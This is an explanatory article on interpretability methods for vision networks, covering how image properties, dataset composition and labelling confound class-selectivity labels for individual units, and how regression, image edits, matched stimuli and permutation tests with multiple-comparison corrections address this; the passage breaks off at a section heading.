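Units can respond to simple image properties, such as how blue or bright a picture is or how much fine detail it contains. Classes differ on average in these properties, so a unit that responds to only one of them can still have a clear preferred class. Cutting out the background does not solve the problem, because the object has a colour and a texture too.

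### How a blue unit gets the label "aeroplane"

Suppose a unit outputs 10 times the share of blue pixels in a picture. A second unit responds only when more than 40 percent of the picture is blue, and outputs 10 times the excess. To keep the arithmetic simple, every picture in a class has the same share of blue pixels:

| Class | Share of blue pixels | Class mean, first unit | Class mean, second unit |
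|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 60% | 6 | 2 |
| Ship | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| Bird | 25% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Car | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |

The first unit's mean activation is higher for classes with a larger share of blue pixels. Its preferred class is "aeroplane", with a selectivity index of 0.45. The second unit's threshold gives it an index of 0.78, which makes it look much more selective, but it responds to aeroplanes no more than the first unit does.

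Skies and seas have this effect in real datasets. *PixelHop* (2019) reports that its image classifier confuses ships with aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and points to the blue backgrounds that both classes share.

Fine texture can mislead in the same way. Fur changes from light to dark every few pixels, whereas clear sky hardly changes, so a unit that responds to fine detail may have its highest mean activations for animals. Even similar classes can differ. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) applied an edge-detection filter to photographs of cats and dogs and compared its output in one fixed region with its output over the whole picture. The ratio differed slightly but significantly between the two classes, although the filter involves no trained network.

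Networks can use such differences. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), networks rely mostly on the averages and covariances of pixels early in training and learn more complex patterns later. Colour also helps classifiers that are not deep networks. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 pictures with hand-designed features and reports that dropping colour channels can make the classes harder to separate.

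An easy first check is to average all the pictures in each class, pixel by pixel. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) recommends these average images for finding cues that a classifier could use as shortcuts. If the average aeroplane picture is mostly blue, blueness is a possible confound for every unit labelled "aeroplane".

### Measuring colour selectivity

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) proposed a colour selectivity index in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*. They take up to 100 image crops that activate a unit most and average them, giving more weight to crops with higher activations. They then treat the colour of each pixel in this average as a point in a three-dimensional colour space, where one axis, b, runs from black through grey to white. If v is the direction in which the colours vary most, then

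colour selectivity index = (1/90) × arccos(b · v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖))

The arccosine gives the angle between the two directions in degrees. A unit whose average crop contains only greys scores 0, and a right angle gives the maximum score of 1.

Their class selectivity index, unlike the one based on class means, uses only these top images:

class selectivity index = (N − M) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of images and M is the number of classes they come from. The index is 1 if all 100 images come from one class and 0 if each comes from a different class. It ignores how evenly the images are divided between classes. A unit with 61 images of monarchs and one image from each of 39 other classes scores 0.61, the same as a unit whose images are spread evenly over 40 classes.

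They applied both indices to VGG-M, a network trained on ImageNet:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Colour-selective | Class-selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 40% | Almost none |
| Second | 256 | 30% | Almost none |
| Third | 512 | About 20% | 5% |
| Fourth | 512 | About 20% | Between the third and fifth layers |
| Fifth | 512 | About 20% | Over 50% with an index above 0.6 |

Colour remains important in the deeper layers, where many units also prefer particular classes. Some units score high on both colour and class selectivity, such as one in the fourth layer that responds to red mushrooms. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, describe deep units that combine colour with shape or surroundings, for example an object against a blue sky.

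The colour index is also confounded, because it describes the colour of the pictures that activate a unit rather than the effect of that colour on the unit. A unit that responds to the shape of a ladybird will have mostly red crops, so it may score high even if it would respond just as strongly to a grey ladybird. A unit that responds to both red and green objects may score low, because averaging its crops produces a dull mixture.

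Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested colour directly by showing the network VGG-19 single-colour images in 100 hues. One unit in a deep layer responded to plain yellow, and the photographs that activated it most all showed buses. They call the unit specific to both the colour and the class. But it scored only 0.22 on their measure of class preference, where 0 means equal activity on every class and 1 means activity on only one. With 20 classes, that score means buses accounted for at most about 26 percent of the unit's total activation. "Yellow" is therefore a better label than "bus", though "yellow bus" may describe its strongest responses.

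Testing with plain colours can also miss a unit's colour preference. Some units that responded to colour in photographs did not respond to any plain image, presumably because they also needed a shape or texture. In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) instead studied each unit's preferences for hue and colour strength by starting from the image patches that activated it most.

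### Counting colour units with grey copies

Comparing each photograph with a greyscale copy measures colour's effect more directly. Engilberge and colleagues subtract a unit's mean activation on the grey copies from its mean on the originals, and call the unit colour-sensitive if the difference exceeds two standard deviations of the differences in its layer. About 7.1 percent of units in every layer met this criterion, although average colour sensitivity fell in deeper layers. The percentage is weak evidence of how much colour matters at different depths, because the threshold adjusts to each layer. If the differences in a layer followed a normal distribution centred on zero, 4.6 percent of its units would qualify whatever the size of the differences.

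Other researchers use a ratio instead of a difference. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) defines the index as 1 − (grey activation / colour activation) and counts a unit as colour-selective if the index is above 0.25. *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks* (Bianco, 2025) uses the ratio itself and counts a unit as colour-selective if the ratio is below 0.25. A unit whose activation falls from 10 to 6 on grey copies is colour-selective by the first rule but not by the second, which requires a fall of more than three quarters.

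By this stricter rule, Bianco found that 1.4 percent of units in the final features of ResNet-18 were colour-selective, compared with 15.5 percent in a vision transformer and about 9 to 12 percent in versions of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. These percentages come from coloured handwritten digits, so they may not hold for photographs. Bianco also used only the 1,000 colour images that activated each unit most. Almost any edit to such images would lower some of their activations, so a fall on the grey copies is likely even if colour doesn't matter. Choosing the images without regard to activation would avoid this problem.

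### Adjusting for image properties by regression

A researcher who has only ordinary photographs can adjust for their simple properties statistically. The first step is to measure each picture's average colour, its brightness (the mean intensity of its pixels), its contrast (the standard deviation of those intensities) and its spatial frequency (how finely light and dark alternate). The researcher then fits

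activation = constant + weighted sum of image properties + class difference

The class difference is how much more the unit responds to a class than expected from its responses to pictures with similar properties. For the first unit in the example, blueness explains every activation, so all the class differences disappear.

A common shortcut is to regress activation on the image properties first and then compare the classes on the residuals. This underestimates the class effect, because the first step also removes the part of it that is correlated with the image properties. Suppose a unit responds only to aeroplanes, which add 5 to its activation, and the image properties explain 60 percent of the variance in the aeroplane label. The mean residuals for aeroplanes and other images will then differ by only 5 × (1 − 0.6) = 2. Regressing activation on class and image properties together recovers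 the full difference of 5.

A weighted sum can also miss part of a simple response. For the second unit, the best straight-line fit of activation to blueness predicts 1.62 for aeroplanes, but the unit outputs 2. The difference of 0.38 is the highest of the five classes, so "aeroplane" remains the preferred class even though the unit responds only to blue. Fitting a curve helps. Comparing classes within narrow bands of blueness also helps, if each band contains pictures from several classes.

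Even a regression that fits well controls only for the properties included in it. For example, a unit that responds to blue at the top of the picture may still look like an aeroplane unit after controlling for average colour, because the average doesn't include where the blue is. Regression can also underestimate a unit's selectivity for school buses if the unit recognises them partly by their yellow paint, because the regression attributes that part of the response to colour.

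### Editing the colour and texture

A researcher can edit copies of a photograph to change one property while keeping the rest the same. With greyscale copies, the blue unit's class means all drop to 0. A unit that detects aeroplanes by their shape should still respond most to the grey aeroplanes.

| Copy | What it removes | What remains, and what the edit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Colour, and edges between equally bright colours | Brightness and most shapes and textures |
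| Hue-shifted | The original hues | Shapes, textures and strong colours, some of them unnatural |
| Different lighting | The original tint of the light | Most differences between the colours of objects |
| Blurred | Fine texture | Average colour, brightness and coarse shape |

Greyscale pictures may be unlike those the network was trained on. VGG-M's top prediction was wrong for 27.5 percent of colour photographs and 51.1 percent of their greyscale copies. Rafegas and colleagues take this as evidence that colour matters, but the copies' unfamiliarity could account for part of the increase. Similarly, a unit may respond less to a grey aeroplane because its inputs from earlier layers have changed, not because it prefers blue. An unchanged activation is easier to interpret, because it shows that the unit doesn't need colour for those pictures.

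Training a network on grey images makes them familiar to it, but also changes the network. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) includes, for comparison, a network trained only on greyscale images, so that network cannot learn to use colour. Zini and colleagues note that many self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, randomly turn some training images grey and train the network to treat them like the originals. Units in these networks may ignore colour because of that training, so testing them does not show what a unit in an ordinary network responds to.

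Hue-shifted copies help to separate a response to blue from a response to unfamiliar pictures. If a unit activates strongly for blue skies and weakly for red, green and purple ones, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the pattern unless only the blue skies are familiar. Adding blue to pictures without skies tests whether the unit responds to the colour or to familiar skies. Zini and colleagues' lighting method makes more realistic copies by simulating light sources from 3,000 to 15,000 kelvin, roughly from orange to blue, but this range is too narrow to show how a unit would respond to a green sky.

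Researchers comparing the effects of two edits also have to consider how strong each edit is. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83 percent when shuffling large patches disrupted overall shape. The paper concludes that such networks do not rely heavily on texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compares edits that destroy similar amounts of the structure separating the classes. With edits matched this way, blurring harmed five convolutional networks more than distorting shapes did, which suggests they rely more on texture. Both papers measure accuracy, but the same problem arises for single units. A unit that loses 40 percent of its activation to blur and 20 percent to greyscale is not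 necessarily twice as sensitive to texture as to colour.

### Matching the images

Another option is to compare classes using pictures with the same colour, brightness, contrast and spatial frequency. With photographs, this can leave an odd selection, such as aeroplanes in hangars and dogs against the sky. Computer-generated pictures give more control.

For *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022) made 200 images of each of nine kinds of object, including beds, chairs, monitors and toilets. They equalised the objects' size and position across classes and gave objects and backgrounds the same average brightness and contrast. They made the backgrounds by scrambling a natural photograph so that it kept its mix of coarse and fine detail but had no recognisable objects.

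They then recorded 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet with random weights, and repeated this for 20 such networks. A unit counted as selective for a class if it responded significantly more to that class than to the others and to scrambled images (p < 0.001).

| Preferred object | Average number of selective units |
|---|---|
| Toilet | 565 |
| Sofa | 339 |
| Monitor | 294 |
| Each of the other six | About 32 |

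If the units had no real preferences, each class would have at most about 22 selective units on average (0.0005 × 43,264, since half of the chance results would go in the wrong direction). The counts for toilets, sofas and monitors are far above 22, although the networks had not learned anything about toilets either. The matching rules out differences in overall brightness, contrast, size or position as the explanation.

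Coarse shape is the most likely explanation. Cheon and colleagues found more selective units for classes whose images produced similar patterns of activity in the network (a correlation of 0.62). These classes tended to be objects with simple outlines. They also presented the units with blurred light and dark dots in random positions, then added up the dots, weighted by the unit's response. For some units selective for toilets, the result resembled a toilet seen from a particular angle. Images with the same average brightness can have very different arrangements of light and dark, and equalising the objects' position makes those arrangements more consistent within each class.

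### Planted watermarks and brightness cues

Unlike matching, which removes a cue from the pictures, Clark and colleagues added one so that they could control whether a network learned to associate it with a class. They tested attribution maps, not class means. An attribution map is a heatmap of how important each pixel is to a network's answer, and researchers often use these maps to look for confounds.

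One experiment used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to train networks in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each class had it, and in the third setting none did. Networks from the confounded setting learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks from the balanced setting scored about 0.89 on both.

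All five mapping methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average part of the picture in every setting, including for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. If the maps revealed learned confounds, the watermark should have received much more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the area's importance, while the type of training, confounded or balanced, explained at most 3 percent.

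A second experiment used brightness in 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded setting, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks learned this cue too, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded images to 0.64 on balanced ones. But the importance that four of the five methods assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned.

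This is good evidence that a highlighted watermark does not prove that the network learned to rely on it. The evidence comes from one type of convolutional network and the methods' default settings, so other networks or settings could do better. It also doesn't apply directly to heatmaps of where a single unit is active, which are calculated differently.

The same design would be useful for single units. If a watermark activates a unit, it changes the difference between the unit's class means only if it is more common in one class of the probing dataset, even if the network's training was confounded. The same is true of grass in pictures of cows. How the unit responds to the watermark depends on the network.

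A researcher could test whether confounded training caused that response by adding the watermark to the same pictures and comparing networks trained in the confounded and balanced settings. A unit in one network usually has no exact counterpart in another, so the researcher would have to compare whole layers, for example by counting how many units in each layer respond to the watermark.

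## How the choice of images changes the label

A class mean depends on both the unit and the pictures, as the watermark example shows, so a researcher can change the label by changing only the pictures.

### One unit, several scores

Suppose a unit outputs 1.0 for any picture of a dog and 0.1 for any other picture. In a dataset with one dog class and nine vehicle classes, its highest class mean is 1.0 and the average over the other classes is 0.1. The selectivity index is (1.0 − 0.1) / (1.0 + 0.1) = 0.82.

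Now suppose the dataset has five dog breeds and five vehicle classes. The highest class mean is still 1.0, but the other nine classes include four breeds, so their average is (4 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.1) / 9 = 0.5. The index falls to 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, although the unit has not changed.

| Dog classes | Vehicle classes | Highest class mean | Average over the others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
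| 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The neuron's label also depends on which classes are in the image set. The label is "dog" if the set has one dog class, the breed with the highest mean activation if it has five breeds, and the name of a vehicle if it has no dogs.

This makes it risky to compare indices across datasets. CIFAR-10 has a single dog class, while ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds among its 1,000 classes. The same unit would score 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.69 on ImageNet, and a reader could easily mistake this for a difference between two networks.

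Correlation has the same problem. If all classes are the same size, the correlation between the unit's activation and its preferred class is 1 with one dog class and 0.33 with five breeds. Merging the breeds into one class restores both scores, but the researcher first has to suspect that the unit responds to dogs in general. A low index with several related classes near the top of the ranking is a good reason to try merging them.

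### When the right label is missing

A picture usually contains things besides the object it is labelled with. Suppose the dataset has no dog class, but 30 percent of the pictures labelled "sofa" have a dog on the sofa. The dog unit's mean for sofas is then 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, compared with 0.1 for every other class, so its label is "sofa", with an index of 0.57.

People appear in many ImageNet pictures but in very few of its class names. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the layers of InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They recorded the activations at one random position in each of a million ImageNet pictures, grouped similar activations, and generated an image to represent each group's average. They then labelled each group with the class it most supported, judged by its estimated effect on the network's output. Groups whose images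 looked like people received labels such as "hammer", "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". Class averaging uses class means instead, but it too can only choose labels from the dataset's classes.

Datasets that label every object in a picture reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out that methods relying on such labels can miss a concept that annotators left out or recorded at a different level of detail. In their method, the researcher writes the list of concepts, and a segmentation model, instead of human annotators, marks the region of a picture that matches each one.

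They tested this on 512 units of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, using combinations of up to three concepts as labels. For each unit's strongest activations, the average overlap with the label was 0.079 with model-generated regions and 0.070 with human ones. For the weakest activations, it was 0.212 and 0.219. The model-generated regions therefore gave labels that fit about as well, and they allowed any concept on the list. A longer list does not help if the pictures contain no examples of what the unit responds to.

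### How the pictures were taken, gathered and labelled

When a researcher averages a channel over all positions, the way the pictures are framed can make the channel appear to prefer one class. Suppose a channel outputs 10 wherever there is fur and 0 elsewhere. If dogs fill 60 percent of their pictures and horses fill 20 percent of theirs, the class means are 6 and 2, so the channel looks like a dog channel, with an index of 0.5 between the two classes. Cropping the horse pictures more tightly would remove the difference. Taking the maximum over positions would too, at least for this simple channel.

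Markings that identify where a picture came from are harder to spot, because they have nothing to do with its subject. Take the hypothetical neuron that responds to one hospital's markings on X-rays, and suppose it outputs 1 when the marking is present and 0 when it isn't:

| Source of the X-rays | Mean, pneumonia | Mean, healthy | Preferred class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marking is on 80% of pneumonia and 20% of healthy X-rays | 0.8 | 0.2 | Pneumonia |
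| All X-rays come from the hospital that uses the marking | 1 | 1 | None |
| The marking is on 20% of pneumonia and 80% of healthy X-rays | 0.2 | 0.8 | Healthy |

The preferred class reverses between the top and bottom rows, although the unit responds to the same thing throughout. The middle row suggests that a researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the classes within each hospital, provided the dataset records where each picture came from. The same check works for photographs from different websites, cameras or stock agencies, any of which may add its own watermark or border.

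Mislabelled pictures are most likely to give a unit the wrong label when the errors are consistent. If a random 20 percent of the pictures labelled "dog" show vehicles instead, the dog unit's class mean falls from 1.0 to 0.82 and its index, with one dog class, from 0.82 to 0.78, but the unit is still labelled "dog". Now suppose a class for the animal "jaguar" is built from a web search, and 70 percent of the results show the car. A unit that outputs 1.0 for cars and 0.1 for everything else has a mean of 0.73 for this class. If no other class contains cars, the unit is labelled "jaguar", and gathering more pictures from the same search will not correct the label. Looking at the pictures that activate the unit most would reveal the mistake.

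### Labelling the same units on two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the labels of real units depend on the probing dataset. They took a ResNet18 trained on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and labelled its units using two other datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts.

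Network Dissection usually counts a unit as active at the positions where its activation is in the top 0.5 percent over the whole dataset. It scores each concept by the intersection over union of these positions and the regions that annotators marked for that concept. The unit is labeled with the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

In the last hidden layer, 123 units passed this threshold on both datasets. Here are some of their labels:

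| Unit | Label on ADE20k | Score | Label on Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Car | 0.218 | Car | 0.156 |
| 9 | Plant | 0.082 | Potted plant | 0.194 |
| 318 | Computer | 0.079 | Television | 0.251 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | Television | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues report in the main text that 60 of the 123 units received very different labels, but they give the number as 69 in the appendix. The count depends partly on judgement. For example, they class "runway" and "airplane" as the same or similar, although a unit that responds to tarmac is not an aeroplane unit. By either count, about half of the labels changed substantially.

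A unit might respond to both pool tables and horses, with each dataset's label capturing only one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their labels. This makes a double preference unlikely for many of the other units, but the check is weak for rare concepts. If a unit is active on 0.5 percent of the total area and horses cover only 0.01 percent, its score for "horse" cannot exceed 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, which is below the threshold, even if the unit is active on every horse.

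Concept frequencies differ a lot between the two collections. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of ADE20k pictures. The framing also differs. Pictures labelled "bedroom" in ADE20k tend to show the whole room, while those in Pascal tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. Because Network Dissection sets its activity threshold separately for each dataset, some positions always count as active, even if nothing in the dataset strongly activates the unit.

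Many of the conflicting labels also had low scores on one dataset. "Tent" only just passed the threshold, with a score of 0.042. Units 454, 484 and 500 scored above 0.1 on both datasets and kept their labels, "car", "water" and "sofa". A stricter threshold would probably have removed some of the disagreements, but would also have left more units without a label.

Some labels would have changed even with new pictures from the same source. Yan and colleagues applied their bootstrap resampling to Network Dissection. On average, a unit's most common label accounted for 79 percent of the resamples in a ResNet-50, 91 percent in a vision transformer and 28 percent in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. These figures cannot be subtracted from the ResNet18 result, because a switch between two similar labels also counts as a change in the bootstrap, but they suggest that relabelling units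 on two random halves of ADE20k would be a useful comparison.

Resampling cannot replace a second dataset, however. Yan and colleagues present their method as a test of whether labels are consistent across probing datasets, but all of their resamples come from the same pictures. If those pictures contain no horses, no resample will produce the label "horse".

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar dependence on the dataset when they explained whole predictions instead of units. For the scene "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, but plaything and road on Pascal. All of these results come from one scene-recognition network and two datasets, so the figure of about half may not hold for other networks or datasets.

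### Pictures and vocabulary varied separately

Changing from ADE20k to Pascal changes both the pictures and the available labels. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) varied them one at a time in *CLIP-Dissect*. Their method uses an image-and-text model to estimate how well each word fits each picture, so the pictures don't need to be labeled. They applied it to the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the correct label is the class name. They used a language model to score how similar each assigned label was to that name, with a maximum score of 1.

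| Probing pictures | Candidate labels | Average similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common English words | 0.37 |
| Broden, which includes ADE20k and Pascal | 20,000 common English words | 0.39 |
| ImageNet validation set | 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation set | 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation set | The ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

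With the vocabulary fixed, the labels were most accurate on pictures like those used in training. Adding Broden to the ImageNet pictures left the score almost unchanged, at 0.52. Including the correct names in the vocabulary, while using the same pictures, raised the score from 0.53 to 0.97.

That last comparison is a best case, because a researcher studying a hidden unit doesn't know which names to include. The advantage of the ImageNet pictures may also be larger for output units than for hidden units, since training ties output units directly to ImageNet classes. CIFAR-100 pictures are tiny, so they differ from ImageNet in sharpness as well as in content.

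### An early warning from a language model

The best-known demonstration that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset uses text rather than images. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the language model BERT, which represents each sentence in its final layer by 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that activated it most in four collections totaling 624,712 sentences: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

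Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection. On Quora, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

To see how general this was, annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron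 has a meaning of its own.

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The sample was small, with 25 sets of sentences for neurons. Some of the variety may come from the annotators, who could report several patterns in one set and differed widely in how many they found.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to two properties of the data. First, each of the four collections occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, and a different collection will have a different group of sentences furthest along that direction.

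There is also some evidence of preferences that hold in all four collections. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs tested. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four. That is far more than chance would produce, but it means that most trends seen in one collection did not hold across all of them.

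The experiment used top sentences instead of class means, so it supports the concern about images only by analogy. More recent work on language models found a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders trained on the model Gemma 2 to look for units that indicate whether a question is answerable. Units that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others. Classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better within a dataset, but their performance on new datasets also varied widely.

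### Should the pictures resemble the training images?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probing dataset similar to the training data, and they suggest a way to measure the similarity. They kept the ResNet18's hidden layers, replaced its final layer, and trained the new layer on each probing dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer matched those predictions 75.7 percent of the time on ADE20k and 63.7 percent on Pascal, so they judge ADE20k to be closer to the original training images. Part of the gap could be due to sample size, since ADE20k also provided almost twice as many images for training the new layer.

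Carter and colleagues give similar advice about their atlases, which can show only activations that occur in the sampled pictures. They warn that the sample has to come from the distribution of interest and be large enough to cover it. They sampled from the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognise, but they also suggest running the method on an unfamiliar dataset to find out what that dataset contains.

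Images that resemble the training set preserve its confounds. If nearly all cows in the training set stand on grass, so will nearly all cows in a representative sample of it. Images chosen to separate cows from grass will look less like the training set. They are better for finding out which part of an image a unit responds to, but images like those in the training set are better for describing how the unit behaves in normal use.

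### Labels that hold only for stated images

A label that holds only for certain images is still useful for some purposes. If a unit's activation reliably separates two classes of X-ray from one group of hospitals, it can help sort new X-rays from those hospitals, whatever feature it responds to. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept this restricted use when they conclude that such explanations apply only to images from the probing dataset's distribution.

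But the restriction can fail without anyone noticing. If a hospital changed the markings on its X-rays while its patients and their illnesses stayed the same, the label "pneumonia" would stop working, even though "adult chest X-rays from these hospitals" would still describe the population accurately. A restricted label also does little to help predict how the network will respond to unusual pictures, which is often why people want to interpret the network.

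For others to judge a restricted claim, a researcher needs to report:

- the population the claim covers, and how the pictures were drawn from it
- the full list of classes, including any that overlap or that the researcher merged, and the number of pictures in each
- who or what assigned the labels, and an estimate of the error rate
- any selection, cropping or resizing, such as keeping only the pictures that the network classifies correctly
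- how the researcher reduced a channel to one number, and whether any threshold was set on the same pictures
- known differences between classes in source, framing or markings, and between the probing and training images

The label should also state the restriction. Another researcher can check a label such as "Among 1,000 ImageNet classes, this unit's mean is highest for beagles, and the next nine classes are also dogs." "Beagle neuron" suggests that the unit would respond less to poodles than to beagles in any set of images. Supporting that broader claim requires at least a second, independent set of images.

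## Shuffled labels and untrained networks as baselines

Before collecting a second set of images, a researcher can run two useful baselines on the first. Shuffling the class labels shows how selective a unit can look by chance. Running the same images through a network with random weights shows how selective its units look without training.

### The permutation test

A permutation test keeps a unit's activations as they are and changes only which label goes with which picture:

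1. Compute the class means and the selectivity index with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the pictures, so that each class keeps its size.
3. Recompute every class mean, take the highest one, whichever class it belongs to, and compute the index again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times, and count the shuffles whose index is at least as high as the real one. Call this number b.
5. Compute p = (1 + b) / (M + 1).

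If the unit has no preference, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the real index is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 indices. Its chance of ranking in the top b + 1 is (b + 1) / (M + 1), which is the p-value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and the conditions it requires.

Phipson and Smyth found in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010) that genetics papers often report a p-value of b / M instead of (b + 1) / (M + 1), where M is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real labels. Without the 1s, the p-value can be exactly 0. In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and no gene has a real effect. About 30 genes would still get a p-value of 0, and no correction for the number of tests could remove them, because 0 multiplied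 by 30,000 is still 0.

Step 3 has to find the highest class mean after every shuffle because the researcher searched for the highest one in the real data. In the earlier example with ten classes of ten pictures, a unit with no preference had an expected highest class mean of 1.49. Suppose that class is "dog". The mean for "dog" will reach 1.49 in about 5 percent of shuffles, which looks like weak evidence of a preference. But the highest of the ten class means will reach 1.49 in roughly half of the shuffles, which correctly suggests no preference.

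When all classes are the same size, the highest class mean and the index give the same p-value. Shuffling doesn't change the overall average, so a higher top mean always leaves a lower average for the other classes. With unequal classes, the smallest class often has the highest mean after a shuffle, which can hide a modest but real preference for a larger class. Dividing each class's difference from the overall average by its standard error, before picking the highest, reduces this problem.

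The test also works for units that output 0 for most pictures. In the earlier example with 1,000 classes of 50 pictures, a unit with no preference that was active on 1 percent of pictures typically had an index of 0.77. Its shuffled indices will also be around 0.77, so the real index will not stand out.

The test assumes that the pictures are independent. If 50 dog pictures are frames from one video, a unit that responds strongly to that video will have a high mean for dogs. Shuffling scatters the frames across classes, so the shuffled means rarely get as high and the p-value is too small. The researcher can avoid this by keeping one frame per video or shuffling whole videos.

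### Correcting for thousands of units

Suppose a researcher tests a layer of 4,096 units with 999 shuffles. The lowest possible p-value is 1/1,000, for a unit whose real index exceeds all 999 shuffled ones. If no unit has a preference, about four units will still have this p-value by chance (4,096 × 0.001), and about 205 will have a p-value of 0.05 or less.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of units, which gives 0.000012. No unit can pass that threshold with 999 shuffles, because passing requires at least 81,919.

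A more efficient method compares each unit with the largest score in the whole layer. The researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all 4,096 units, records the highest index that any of them reaches, and repeats this for all 999 shuffles. A unit's corrected p-value is then

corrected p = (1 + number of shuffles whose largest index is at least the unit's real index) / 1,000

Here are two invented units from such a layer:

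| Unit | Real index | Own shuffles that reach it | p | Layer maxima that reach it | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0 | 0.001 | 12 | 0.013 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.001 | 380 | 0.381 |

Both units beat all of their own shuffles, but in 380 of the 999 shuffles some unit in the layer reached 0.40. Only unit A passes at the 5 percent level. This method limits the chance of any false finding in the layer to 5 percent. It also accounts for units that respond alike, because every unit gets the same shuffled labels.

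Raw indices, however, are not comparable across units. Chance alone gives rarely active units much higher indices, so they would set the layer maximum. A unit active on half of the pictures with a real index of 0.5 would then fail, even though chance gave such units only about 0.18 in the earlier example. The remedy is to express every index, real or shuffled, as a number of standard deviations above that unit's own shuffled average before taking the maximum.

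A researcher who can tolerate a few mistakes can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the units that pass. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 4,096. The first k units pass. This procedure is guaranteed to keep the false discovery rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent or correlated in certain ways.

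With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and at least 82 units must reach it for any to pass at that value. If 300 units reach it, all 300 pass, and about four of them are probably false positives. If only 60 reach it and no higher p-value qualifies, none pass, although most of the 60 are probably real. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.0001, and only nine units need to reach it.

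### Shuffling within the same background

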